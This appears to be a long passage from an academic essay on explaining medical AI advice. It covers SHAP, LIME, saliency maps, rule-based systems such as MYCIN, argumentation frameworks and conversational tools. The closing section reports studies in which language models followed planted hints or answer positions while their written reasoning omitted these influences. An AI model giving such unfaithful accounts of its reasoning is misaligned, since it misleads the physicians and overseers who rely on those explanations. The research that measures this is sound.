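Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its inputs, a method they called SHAP. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

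F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the model's average output when it is given only the features in S. The formula is equivalent to revealing the patient's features to the model one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score, and averaging each feature's changes over every possible order.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the average score plus the feature numbers exactly equals the patient's score. Second, a missing feature gets zero. Third, if developers change the model so that a feature contributes more in every combination of features, its number cannot fall.

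The exact calculation is rarely practical, since even 20 features have more than a million combinations. Software therefore estimates the values from samples, and it often treats the features as independent. It may then combine kidney disease with ages drawn from all patients, including young ones, although kidney disease is much more common in old people.

### An example with two risk factors

A simplified PE-TER might use only two risk factors, a past bleed and kidney disease. Its score for "treat" would depend on the information it is given about them.

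| What the model knows | Score for "treat" |
|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 0.70 |
| Past bleed only | 0.50 |
| Kidney disease only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.55 |

Dr. Parker's patient has both the bleed and the kidney disease, so the score is 0.55. Adding the bleed first lowers the score by 0.20, and adding the kidney disease then raises it by 0.05. Adding the kidney disease first lowers the score by 0.10, and adding the bleed then lowers it by another 0.05. The Shapley value for the bleed is the average of −0.20 and −0.05, which is −0.125. For kidney disease it is the average of −0.10 and +0.05, which is −0.025. The two values add up to −0.15, the change in the score from 0.70 to 0.55.

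The arithmetic is correct, but Dr. Parker would probably conclude that the kidney disease counted slightly against treatment. Her patient has bled, and in such patients it counted in favour. The value of −0.025 averages two opposite effects, only one of which applies to this patient.

A colleague who reasoned this way could have said: "Kidney disease normally makes me wary of anticoagulants. But this patient bled on a drug that built up because the kidneys couldn't clear it. We can use a different one, so the old bleed worries me less than it would in someone with healthy kidneys." Dr. Parker could then look up which drug the patient was taking. She learns from the colleague that the kidney disease and the old bleed interact, in which direction, and why.

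Even the full table does not contain the last of these. The model may have picked up a pattern that reflects drug choice, or patients with both conditions may have done well because they received closer monitoring, as the pneumonia patients with asthma did. The four scores would be the same in either case.

LIME can give another answer. Suppose it uses each row of the table once. If all four rows count equally, LIME also gives kidney disease −0.025. If removing a risk factor halves a row's weight, the figure is zero, and if it cuts the weight to a quarter, the figure is +0.02. So the sign depends on how narrowly someone defines "similar patients", a setting that a physician would probably never see.

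### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. To find one, software alters the patient's record, runs the model again, and keeps the smallest change that leads to different advice. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, note that people find these explanations easy to understand because they often explain things by contrast themselves. Finding a useful one takes a lot of computing and can be difficult. For example, it may be true that the advice would differ if the patient were 30 years younger, but the patient can't act on that.

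Suppose PE-TER recommends treatment for scores of 0.52 or more. For Dr. Parker's patient, removing the bleed raises the score to 0.60, and the advice stays the same. Removing the kidney disease lowers it to 0.50, and the advice changes to monitoring. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that PE-TER would not have recommended treatment if the patient's kidneys had been healthy. A physician who saw only this explanation would think that the kidney disease was the reason to treat, while one who saw only the Shapley values would think it was a reason not to, even though both explanations follow from the same table.

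### How saliency maps work

Saliency maps apply similar ideas to images. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, where each cell represents a fairly large area of the image, so its maps are blurry. Occlusion maps show how far the score drops when each part of the image is covered in turn.

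All of these methods produce coloured overlays that look much the same to a physician. If the bright area covers the tumour, the physician may naturally assume that the model found it.

### Tests with randomised models

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Randomizing every layer erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change completely.

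Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized parts of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same picture however much of the network they randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

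In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise meaningless answers. It did no better than guessing on new images, yet the maps from Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit. A similar map from a useless medical model could convincingly outline an organ.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly corrected this result by showing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. In a picture of a single object, a map has little else to highlight. The researchers built images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to identify, and it passed the test. The 2018 test is still a good reason not to judge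 a map by its appearance, but it is now a weaker reason to reject particular methods.

A map could pass this test by changing along with the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Another kind of test removes the pixels that the map marks as important and checks whether the model's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, explains that painting over pixels with a fixed colour creates images unlike any the model has learned from, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Newer tests instead fill the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels.

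*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) used such a test on classifiers that distinguish malignant from benign findings in mammograms. In 94% to 99% of the images, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the score more than removing the least highlighted ones. So these maps did contain information about what the classifiers used, which is more than the early criticism might suggest.

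### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

Physicians care most about whether a saliency map points to the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a separate group marked the same images to measure human performance.

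Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its hottest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often than the point radiologists chose. It did significantly worse than the radiologists on seven of the ten findings, and for lung lesions the gap was 66%. The maps were worst for small findings and those with complicated shapes, perhaps because Grad-CAM produces a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide. One would therefore expect a poor map for a clot in a thin outer artery of the lung, although Saporta and colleagues tested X-rays, not CT scans.

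A model can also be accurate while its map is poor. The network was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the device in only about 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues concluded that a misplaced hot spot alone does not show whether the map is faithful and the model relies on something other than the device, or the model uses the device and the map is wrong. In the second case, a physician might reject good advice because of the map.

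Jaheen's study covers 1,345 mammograms with known cancers and three kinds of neural network. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do, which makes cancers in dense breasts harder to see. The point Grad-CAM highlighted most strongly fell on 58% of the cancers in non-dense breasts but only 44% of those in dense breasts.

Much of this difference arose because dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that the maps located badly in any breast. After Jaheen adjusted for such differences, Grad-CAM still missed about 8 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Jaheen also replaced each cancer in the images with surrounding tissue and measured how far the classifier's score fell. It fell less in dense breasts, so the classifiers relied less on the cancer there,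 and to some extent the worse maps reflected this accurately. The images were digitised films, so the results may not apply to modern digital mammograms.

The results are worse for models that answer questions about images in text. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested heat maps from several of these models on chest X-rays. They divided each image into 256 patches, covered the patches one by one, and measured how much this affected the model's answer. In three versions of Google's MedGemma, the highlighted patches tended to affect the answer slightly less than the others, with rank correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second set of X-rays the correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06, so in both sets the highlighted areas had very little to do with the answer.

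Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with or without the image 99.1% of the time. A heat map over the X-ray cannot explain an answer that hardly depended on the X-ray.

Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these models with two conventional X-ray classifiers, whose maps located the radiologists' findings better than chance. The difference is smaller than they suggest, because one of the classifiers, DenseNet121, placed only 21% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines, and some of the MedGemma maps did equally well. The patch test is therefore the stronger evidence against the MedGemma maps. The models were small, so larger ones might behave differently.

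### Methods that contradict one another

Different methods often give different explanations of the same output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four benchmarks. Methods that people widely treat as interchangeable ranked the importance of features differently, with a median correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

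It also reports that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can have every property on a short list of desirable ones, which includes the numbers adding up to the output and a form of faithfulness. Better engineering will therefore not produce a method that satisfies everyone.

However, a disagreement between methods does not always mean that one is wrong. They may measure different quantities, as the Shapley value and the counterfactual explanation did for the kidney disease. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that two methods explain the same output and start from the same baseline before concluding anything from their disagreement. A researcher can check this, but Dr. Parker sees only one explanation on her screen and would not know that another method disagreed.

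Explanations can also change when the advice does not. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact numbers with ranges, such as an age with an age band. The predicted category changed in 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but a large majority of cases received a materially different SHAP attribution. The order of the features barely changed, which is reassuring for a physician who only wants to know what mattered most. With LIME, rerunning the method on the same case changed the order more than switching to ranges did, because LIME draws its altered copies of the case at random.

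### The "false hope" critique

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods offer false hope in health care, at least for decisions about individual patients. One of their objections, which Ploug and Holm repeat, is that a heat map marks an area without showing which feature in it mattered. A bright patch over an artery could reflect the clot, a blur from the patient's breathing, or a texture that means nothing to a radiologist. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the rest of the argument, which is that users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular patient, so they fall back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues accepted that the methods can help people examine how a model behaves in general.

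Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to explanations that come from a second algorithm built to imitate a black-box model. The imitation must be imperfect, since a perfect one could replace the black box, so its explanation may not match how the black box produced its output. They call the result "ersatz understanding", the user's false impression of having understood the model. They also warn that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that people readily make a story out of a few plausible factors.

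They conclude that regulators should not require such explanations and should rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the system would then advise. Dr. Parker could have deleted the kidney disease from the record, seen the score fall from 0.55 to 0.50, and so discovered the effect that the Shapley value did not show. Changing the inputs, unlike using the controls that Kempt and Nagel reject, does not let her alter how the system interprets data until she likes the result.

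### Three replies

One reply is that every explanation simplifies. Physics students learn about frictionless planes, and passengers find the right station using an underground railway map that distorts distances. Philosophers of science call such deliberate simplifications idealisations. Lundberg and Lee explicitly define an explanation of a complex model as an "interpretable approximation" of it, so readers should expect it to be imperfect.

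This is a fair answer to the claim that imperfect imitations cannot explain anything. But an idealisation is useful only if it leaves out things that do not matter for its purpose and the user knows roughly what they are. Passengers know not to measure walking distances on the railway map. In the version of LIME that gives kidney disease a weight of zero, the formula gives this patient a score of about 0.53, above the threshold for treatment, whether or not the kidneys are healthy. The real model would recommend monitoring if the kidneys were healthy, so the formula omits the fact that the advice depends on. Displaying the formula's error, as Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, would warn Dr. Parker that it fits poorly but would not show where.

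Cinà and colleagues reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that the problem with heat maps mostly affects images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself, while an entry in a patient's record does. If a method singles out a patient's weight and blood glucose, a physician can consider whether it makes sense for the model to rely on them. They are right, and this makes attributions for records more useful than heat maps. But these attributions can still mislead when read literally, as the Shapley value for "kidney disease" did even though the term's meaning is clear.

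The most convincing reply is that explanation methods help people find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers, which they could not have learned from its accuracy alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism".

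Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe a model that researchers at Mount Sinai hospital in New York built to identify high-risk patients from X-rays. It worked very well there but performed far worse at other hospitals, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that staff used for patients in intensive care. A heat map that repeatedly highlighted something other than the lungs could have alerted the developers to the problem before anyone tested the model elsewhere.

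Developers can tolerate a method that is often wrong about individual cases, because they can look at hundreds of explanations, notice a pattern and test it with an experiment, whereas a physician treating one patient has only one explanation. Cinà and colleagues think physicians can still contribute by reporting suspicious explanations, which might reveal faults that appear only after a hospital starts using a system. Such reports would help future patients more than the present one.

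### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and concludes that developers should stop explaining black boxes and instead build models simple enough to read, such as decision trees, short rule lists and point scores like PESI. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues report that Rudin also denies that such models must be less accurate and attributes the apparent trade-off to poor modelling. They find this too optimistic in general, because they think modern neural networks may be better for some applications.

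The evidence on whether readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes depends on the kind of data. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable model for predicting strokes that matched the most accurate machine-learning method. Babic and colleagues, who criticise only explanations of black boxes, agree that simple models often do as well when the data consist of relatively few meaningful facts about a patient. They expect simple models to be meaningfully less accurate on images and genetic data. This suggests that PE-TER could use a neural network to look for clots on the scan and a readable model to make a recommendation based on the clot, the bleed and the kidney disease.

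Developers are also trying to build readable models for images. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray classifier that scores each patch of the image separately and combines the scores. The classifier calculates its result from these scores, so a map of them accurately shows which patches affected the result, but it does not show what the model found in a patch.

Simple models stop being readable when they grow. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds of important terms, and Amann, Vetter and colleagues report doubts that any type of model is transparent at every size. The simplified PE-TER is readable because it has only two risk factors and the whole model is a table of four scores. Dr. Parker could see at once that kidney disease raises the score in patients who have bled, but she would still have to find out why.

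Babic and colleagues think some decisions require readable models, even if those models are less accurate. Their example is a system that decides which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines. Patients who lose out are owed rules that are fixed in advance and that everyone can inspect.

### How far these methods supply discursive reasons

Feature attributions can only partly meet the condition of medical relevance. They identify facts that matter in medicine, such as an old bleed, but the physician has to supply the connection between the fact and the treatment. Heat maps provide even less, only a location. Software can turn attributions into sentences that look like an argument, but any error in the attributions carries over into the sentences.

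Both the method and the model affect whether the highlighted factors played a part in producing the advice, so a hospital should ask for tests of the particular combination it is buying. Grad-CAM maps of mammogram classifiers passed a basic test of this kind, but MedGemma's attention maps did not. A method that passes on average may still mislead about an individual patient. With a readable model, physicians can see which factors produced the advice. A counterfactual explanation is reliable for the one change it describes, because anyone can rerun the model with that change and check the result.

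None of the methods gives physicians an answer when they object to the substance of a model's advice. If Dr. Parker objects that kidney disease should not make treatment more attractive, no heat map, Shapley value or counterfactual can justify the model's advice or revise it. A readable model cannot either, but she can at least identify the rule she objects to and raise it with the developers.

The methods also do not make anyone answerable for the advice, and Babic and colleagues think they can make it harder to establish who is responsible. If the patient takes the full dose and bleeds, an investigator who finds a Shapley value of −0.025 in the file may conclude that PE-TER treated the kidney disease as a reason for caution, and look elsewhere for the mistake.

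## Systems built to explain by rules, arguments or conversation

Feature attribution has to reconstruct what an already trained model did. Some developers instead started from reasons, which they or their medical experts wrote down in advance as rules or arguments. Others added a conversational interface to a trained model so that users can choose what to ask about it. These designs show how far software can fill a colleague's role in a discussion.

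### Rules that explain the advice

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, helped physicians identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. It used if-then rules from medical experts. Under one rule, an organism is probably *Neisseria*, with a strength of 0.8 out of 1, if it is round and gram-negative (it doesn't keep the violet colour of a standard laboratory stain). MYCIN searched for rules that could identify the organism, then for the facts those rules needed, and asked the physician for any fact it could not infer.

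*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes two commands that let physicians follow this process. In one consultation, a physician types WHY in response to MYCIN's question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, a rule gives strong evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

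Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain, to a rule that uses the category to identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down the chain, to show how MYCIN established a fact. It established that the organism can live without oxygen by applying another rule, and that the organism is gram-negative from the physician's answer to question 11.

MYCIN could answer because it recorded every goal it had pursued, every rule it had tried and why each unsuccessful rule had failed. Physicians could also ask afterwards why it had ruled out a particular organism. Its explanations came from the same rules that produced the advice, rather than from an approximation such as LIME, so they easily met the condition that a reason must have played a part in producing the advice. But physicians could not use WHY or HOW to dispute a rule they thought was wrong.

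### What the rules left out

MYCIN's rules explained less than the people who wrote them expected. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with them. One rule says not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason, since it needed only the child's age to apply the rule. A physician who knows the reason can also see when to break the rule. If a child had a life-threatening infection that no safer drug could treat, treating it would matter more than avoiding stained teeth.

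MYCIN also could not justify the order of its reasoning steps. Experts had deliberately ordered the conditions within a rule, but nobody had recorded why. MYCIN tried the rules in numerical order, so it often tested one possibility before another only because someone had entered the rule for it earlier.

In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), Swartout made a similar complaint about the Digitalis Advisor, a program that calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. In informal trials, medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. When one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

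The program could describe its steps, but many of them were bookkeeping. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a list. The programmers had known why each step was there, but the program could run without those reasons. Swartout compared this to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

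Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, which wrote the dosing program from medical facts and general principles and recorded which of them led to each step. One principle was that if something makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, patients who have it should get less of the drug. One fact was that high blood calcium and too much digitalis can cause the same dangerous heart rhythm. Together, the principle and the fact justified reducing the dose for a patient with high calcium. This justification was medically relevant and had also shaped the program. However, someone had to write down the causes first, and XPLAIN covered only three of the factors that make patients sensitive to digitalis.

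MYCIN compares less badly with human experts than it first appears to, because Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could justify them only slowly and tentatively. Experts seem to skip steps that stay the same from patient to patient. Some of the explanations they do give are false. For example, teachers long told students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. A colleague can at least look up the real mechanism when an unusual case makes it important.

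MYCIN's rules had identifiable authors. Clancey recalled labelling a printout of them "What Mycin Knows" and later thinking that it really represented what three named physicians knew. Those physicians could have defended a rule if asked, but, like the committee behind a clinical guideline, they had not examined the patient.

### Criticism of the physician's own plan

Perry Miller, a physician and computer scientist at Yale University, designed ATTENDING, a system that criticised a physician's plan for anaesthesia after the physician had made it. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) argued that programs which simulate a physician's decisions in effect tell physicians how to practise medicine. In anaesthesia, competent physicians often make different choices.

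*Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care* (Rennels and Miller, 1988) describes how the program ATTENDING critiqued anaesthetic plans. The physician used menus to enter the patient's conditions, the operation and a proposed plan. ATTENDING represented the possible plans as paths through a network, and each step on a path had a list of risks for particular kinds of patients. The program compared the physician's path with alternatives that might be less risky, then assembled a critique from prepared words and phrases.

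In one example, a physician plans to use thiopental to anesthetize a man who has severe asthma and may have a low blood volume. According to the critique, thiopental could narrow his airways and lower his blood pressure. The suggested alternative is ketamine, which widens the airways and supports blood pressure. The physician makes the final choice.

This comes close to a second opinion as Kempt and Nagel define it, which includes criticism of the first diagnosis. The physician commits to a plan before seeing any advice, as their rule of disagreement also requires. The criticism is medically relevant and includes the risks that the program used to compare the plans. With a similar system for embolism, Dr. Parker could enter "monitoring" and read that it leaves the patient exposed to another clot, while a full dose would reduce that risk but make bleeding more likely. She would then know that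 she had to justify the risk of another clot.

An anaesthetist could change her plan and get a new critique, but she couldn't reply to the critique itself. If she thought a fall in blood pressure would be easy to treat in this patient, ATTENDING couldn't consider that objection. She might also have different priorities from the program's. VQ-ATTENDING, a related program for ventilator settings, inferred the goals of treatment and stated them before criticising the settings. Rennels and Miller asked what such a program should do when the physician's goals differ from its own, and suggested that it could criticise the goals too.

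Both programs were research prototypes, although Miller used ATTENDING experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists. *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules* describes a later system that takes the same approach. It checks prescriptions against five guidelines on cardiovascular risk and explains why a physician should not prescribe a treatment that the guidelines advise against. With both the earlier programs and the later system, the physician remains responsible for the decision and, unlike a colleague, the software does not share the blame if its criticism is bad.

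### How a program can weigh arguments

Computational argumentation is a field of AI that studies how programs can draw conclusions from conflicting arguments. Unlike MYCIN's commands, its methods take objections into account when calculating a conclusion. The best-known method, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, ignores the content of the arguments and considers only which ones attack which others.

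Four arguments about Dr. Parker's patient are enough to show how it works. The ulcer and the mistaken report are invented.

- Clot: Give the full dose, because the scan shows a clot and another one could be fatal.
- Bleed: Monitor without drugs, because the patient has bled from the gut and could bleed again.
- Repair: The old bleed is not a reason to avoid the drug, because a specialist found the ulcer that caused it and treated it.
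- Mix-up: Nobody can rely on the report of that treatment, because it belongs to another patient.

Clot and Bleed attack each other, because they recommend incompatible treatments. Repair attacks Bleed, and Mix-up attacks Repair. Formally, an argumentation framework is a pair ⟨AR, attacks⟩, where AR is the set of arguments and attacks ⊆ AR × AR lists the pairs in which one argument attacks another. Castagna, Garton and colleagues (2023), in *EQRbot*, set out the definitions that determine which arguments survive. In slightly simplified form, they are:

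- A set S is conflict-free if no argument in S attacks another argument in S or itself.
- S defends an argument X if, for every argument Y that attacks X, some argument in S attacks Y.
- S is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- S is complete if it is admissible and contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded set is the smallest complete set, and a preferred set is a complete set that cannot be made any larger.

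To find the grounded set, a program starts with the arguments that nobody has attacked. It adds any arguments they defend, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The result changes as people raise new arguments.

| Arguments so far | Grounded set | Preferred sets |
|---|---|---|
| Clot, Bleed | Empty | {Clot} and {Bleed} |
| Clot, Bleed, Repair | {Clot, Repair} | {Clot, Repair} |
| Clot, Bleed, Repair, Mix-up | {Mix-up} | {Clot, Mix-up} and {Bleed, Mix-up} |

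When Clot and Bleed are the only arguments, each can be defended against the other. The cautious result is to accept neither, while the preferred sets show that either position is coherent. Repair breaks the tie by defeating Bleed, so the program recommends the full dose. Once someone discovers the mix-up, Repair fails and Clot and Bleed are tied again.

Some versions of the method use the patient's values to break such a tie. If the patient considers avoiding a bleed more important than avoiding a clot, Clot's attack on Bleed no longer succeeds. The grounded set is then {Bleed, Mix-up}, and the program recommends monitoring. Dr. Parker can see that the recommendation depends on the patient's priorities, which a feature attribution could not have shown her.

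Here an objection can change the advice, and anyone can trace how it did so. But the program cannot distinguish good objections from bad ones. If someone enters the argument that Repair does not count because the ulcer was treated on a Friday, it has the same effect as Mix-up until someone enters an argument against it. A physician could therefore get almost any recommendation by continuing to add objections, much as Kempt and Nagel feared with adjustable controls. The method meets the condition of openness to objection on the merits only if people with medical knowledge check the arguments.

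### EQRbot

Castagna and colleagues built EQRbot for CONSULT, a system that helps patients manage chronic conditions. CONSULT uses clinical guidelines, health records, readings from wearable sensors, and the preferences of patients and clinicians. It computes the acceptable arguments and turns them into written explanations, which EQRbot delivers through the messaging service Telegram.

The explanations follow a template based on the work of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. It includes the patient's situation, the expert source that recommends the treatment, the treatment's intended result and the value it promotes. The template comes with ten critical questions, such as whether the source is trustworthy, whether other experts agree and whether there are alternatives. Each question can become an objection to the recommendation, so the designers try to anticipate the good ones.

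In the paper's example, a pregnant user has a fever and a headache from COVID-19. EQRbot recommends paracetamol and cites guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The user asks why it relies on these guidelines, why it chose this field of medicine and whether she could take something else. EQRbot answers the last question by saying that paracetamol is the most appropriate treatment because she is pregnant.

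She can phrase her questions freely, but EQRbot answers by finding the stored explanation that shares the most words with her question. It would handle an objection that paracetamol had made her ill last year in the same way. CONSULT could take the reaction into account if it were in her health record, but she would have to restart the conversation for EQRbot to receive the new explanations. EQRbot gives a random reply to input that makes no sense. It also chooses at random when several initial explanations are acceptable, which would be a serious flaw if they favoured different treatments, as Clot and Bleed do.

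EQRbot gives medically relevant explanations drawn from the arguments that produced the recommendation, but the user cannot change it by arguing. The bot names an organisation behind the advice and refers users to a health professional when a question requires one. Castagna and colleagues had not yet tested it with patients. In a seven-day pilot study of CONSULT, patients who used an earlier chatbot with fixed menus missed the natural flow of a conversation with their doctor.

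### Turning a trained model's output into arguments

Writing arguments by hand is slow, and much of medical AI learns from data instead. ANTIDOTE, a research project with partners in five European countries, aimed to combine trained models with argumentation. *HiTZ@Antidote* (Agerri, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned system for student clinicians that would suggest a diagnosis, argue for it and against the alternatives, and answer further questions.

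Early on, the project released a collection of 622 questions from Spanish medical exams with comments by volunteer doctors. The comments explain why the right answer is right and why the others are wrong, which is unusual in such collections. A model could learn from them to give contrastive explanations.

The design makes it harder to know whether the arguments played a part in the diagnosis, because one model predicts the diagnosis and another selects the arguments. The second model may use medical knowledge that the first lacks. Agerri and colleagues planned to measure how much the generated arguments overlap with doctors' arguments, and to have medical students judge whether the generated arguments are relevant and sufficient and whether they address doubts and objections. These are good tests of medical quality, but an argument could pass all of them and still give reasons that had nothing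 to do with the prediction.

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, showed simple arguments of this kind to eight physicians from two German hospitals. The physicians read ten real cases of people who had briefly lost consciousness. The possible causes were an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological causes. The physicians had considerable experience with such diagnoses but very little with AI.

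Each physician made a diagnosis and explained it, then rated three arguments for the model's diagnosis. One patient had felt dizzy during a game of Monopoly and passed out on the way to the toilet. The attribution-based argument was that the patient had very likely fainted, because the episodes happened only when the patient was standing or walking, and lying down helped. The counterfactual argument was that different findings, such as signs of epilepsy in a recording of brain activity, would have pointed to another diagnosis. The third argument was a set of reasons to rule out the alternatives.

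The physicians found the attribution-based arguments the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They also rated these arguments somewhat more complete, although every argument used only two features for each diagnosis it supported or ruled out. But most physicians gave all three types low scores when asked whether they would use a similar explanation with a colleague.

In interviews, they said that nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how certain the model's predictions were. This objection is sensible because a physician who repeats an argument to a colleague vouches for it. They also disliked getting the same types of argument for every case, regardless of difficulty. Some wanted more information, such as statistics about similar patients, while others worried that it would overload them.

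The physicians' own explanations were sometimes very similar in form to the software's. Most often they said the case was typical of the disease. They also often ruled out other diagnoses, although they had given low ratings to the software's attempts to do so. This suggests they objected less to the kind of argument than to the particular facts in it. The study is small and measured only opinions. The physicians also hardly needed help, since all eight chose the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases.

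The way Liedeker and colleagues prepared the arguments is more troubling. They used LIME to find the two most influential features, but replaced any that medical experts had not listed as relevant to the diagnosis with a less influential one from the list. This made the arguments more medically sensible but less faithful to the model. If the model had relied on an absurd feature, the physicians would not have found out and might have rated its argument as plausible.

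### Conversation with a trained model

TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets people question a trained model in ordinary language. Suppose Dr. Parker asks how much kidney disease matters to PE-TER's advice for patients over 70. A language model translates her question into a short formal query to select those patients and measure the importance of kidney disease. Another part of the software runs the query on the data and the trained model and puts the result into a sentence. Because the language model only translates the question, it cannot make up the figures.

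TalkToModel can run several feature attribution methods, test which one best reflects the model's behaviour and report the result from that method. It can also find counterfactual explanations and calculate how often the model is right for a particular group. In a test with a model that predicts diabetes, 73% of participating health workers agreed that they would use TalkToModel rather than a conventional point-and-click display. This agreement doesn't show that TalkToModel improved their decisions.

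Such a conversation would help Dr. Parker considerably. She could ask what PE-TER would recommend if her patient's kidneys were healthy, or how accurate it had been for patients with both kidney disease and an old bleed. But if the system mistranslated her question, she would get a correct answer to a different one.

The physician's questions determine which facts about the model she sees, but they cannot change the model. When she asks about healthy kidneys, the software runs PE-TER on an altered copy of the record and does not change the recommendation for her actual patient. If she objects that the comparison group is too healthy, the software has no query that matches her objection. It could show her who was in the group, but it could not defend the comparison or withdraw the advice. Developers could let the language model answer the objection directly, but then nothing would ensure that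 its answer matched what PE-TER had done.

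## Whether a language model's stated reasons produced its answer

A language model can give a recommendation and the reasons for it in the same reply, so it needs no separate explanation method. Suppose Dr. Parker copies her patient's record into one and asks what to do. It recommends the full dose on the grounds that a second clot could be fatal and that this danger outweighs the risk of another bleed. This is a reasonable medical argument, but the record also contained a line from the night doctor, "Plan: full-dose anticoagulation". Dr. Parker cannot tell from the reply whether the argument led to the recommendation or the model followed the plan and added the argument.

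Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought. Reasoning models, which developers train to do this at length, put the steps in a separate trace and then write a shorter reply for the user. Such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* describes plausibility as being convincing, whether or not the explanation is accurate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, classified 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI treated the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer.

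### How researchers test stated reasons

One test adds a known influence on the model's answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

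Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested reasoning models in 2025 by putting an answer into the prompt as a hint. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The researchers know one cause of the answer because they put it there, but the test provides little evidence about whether the other reasons in the explanation mattered.

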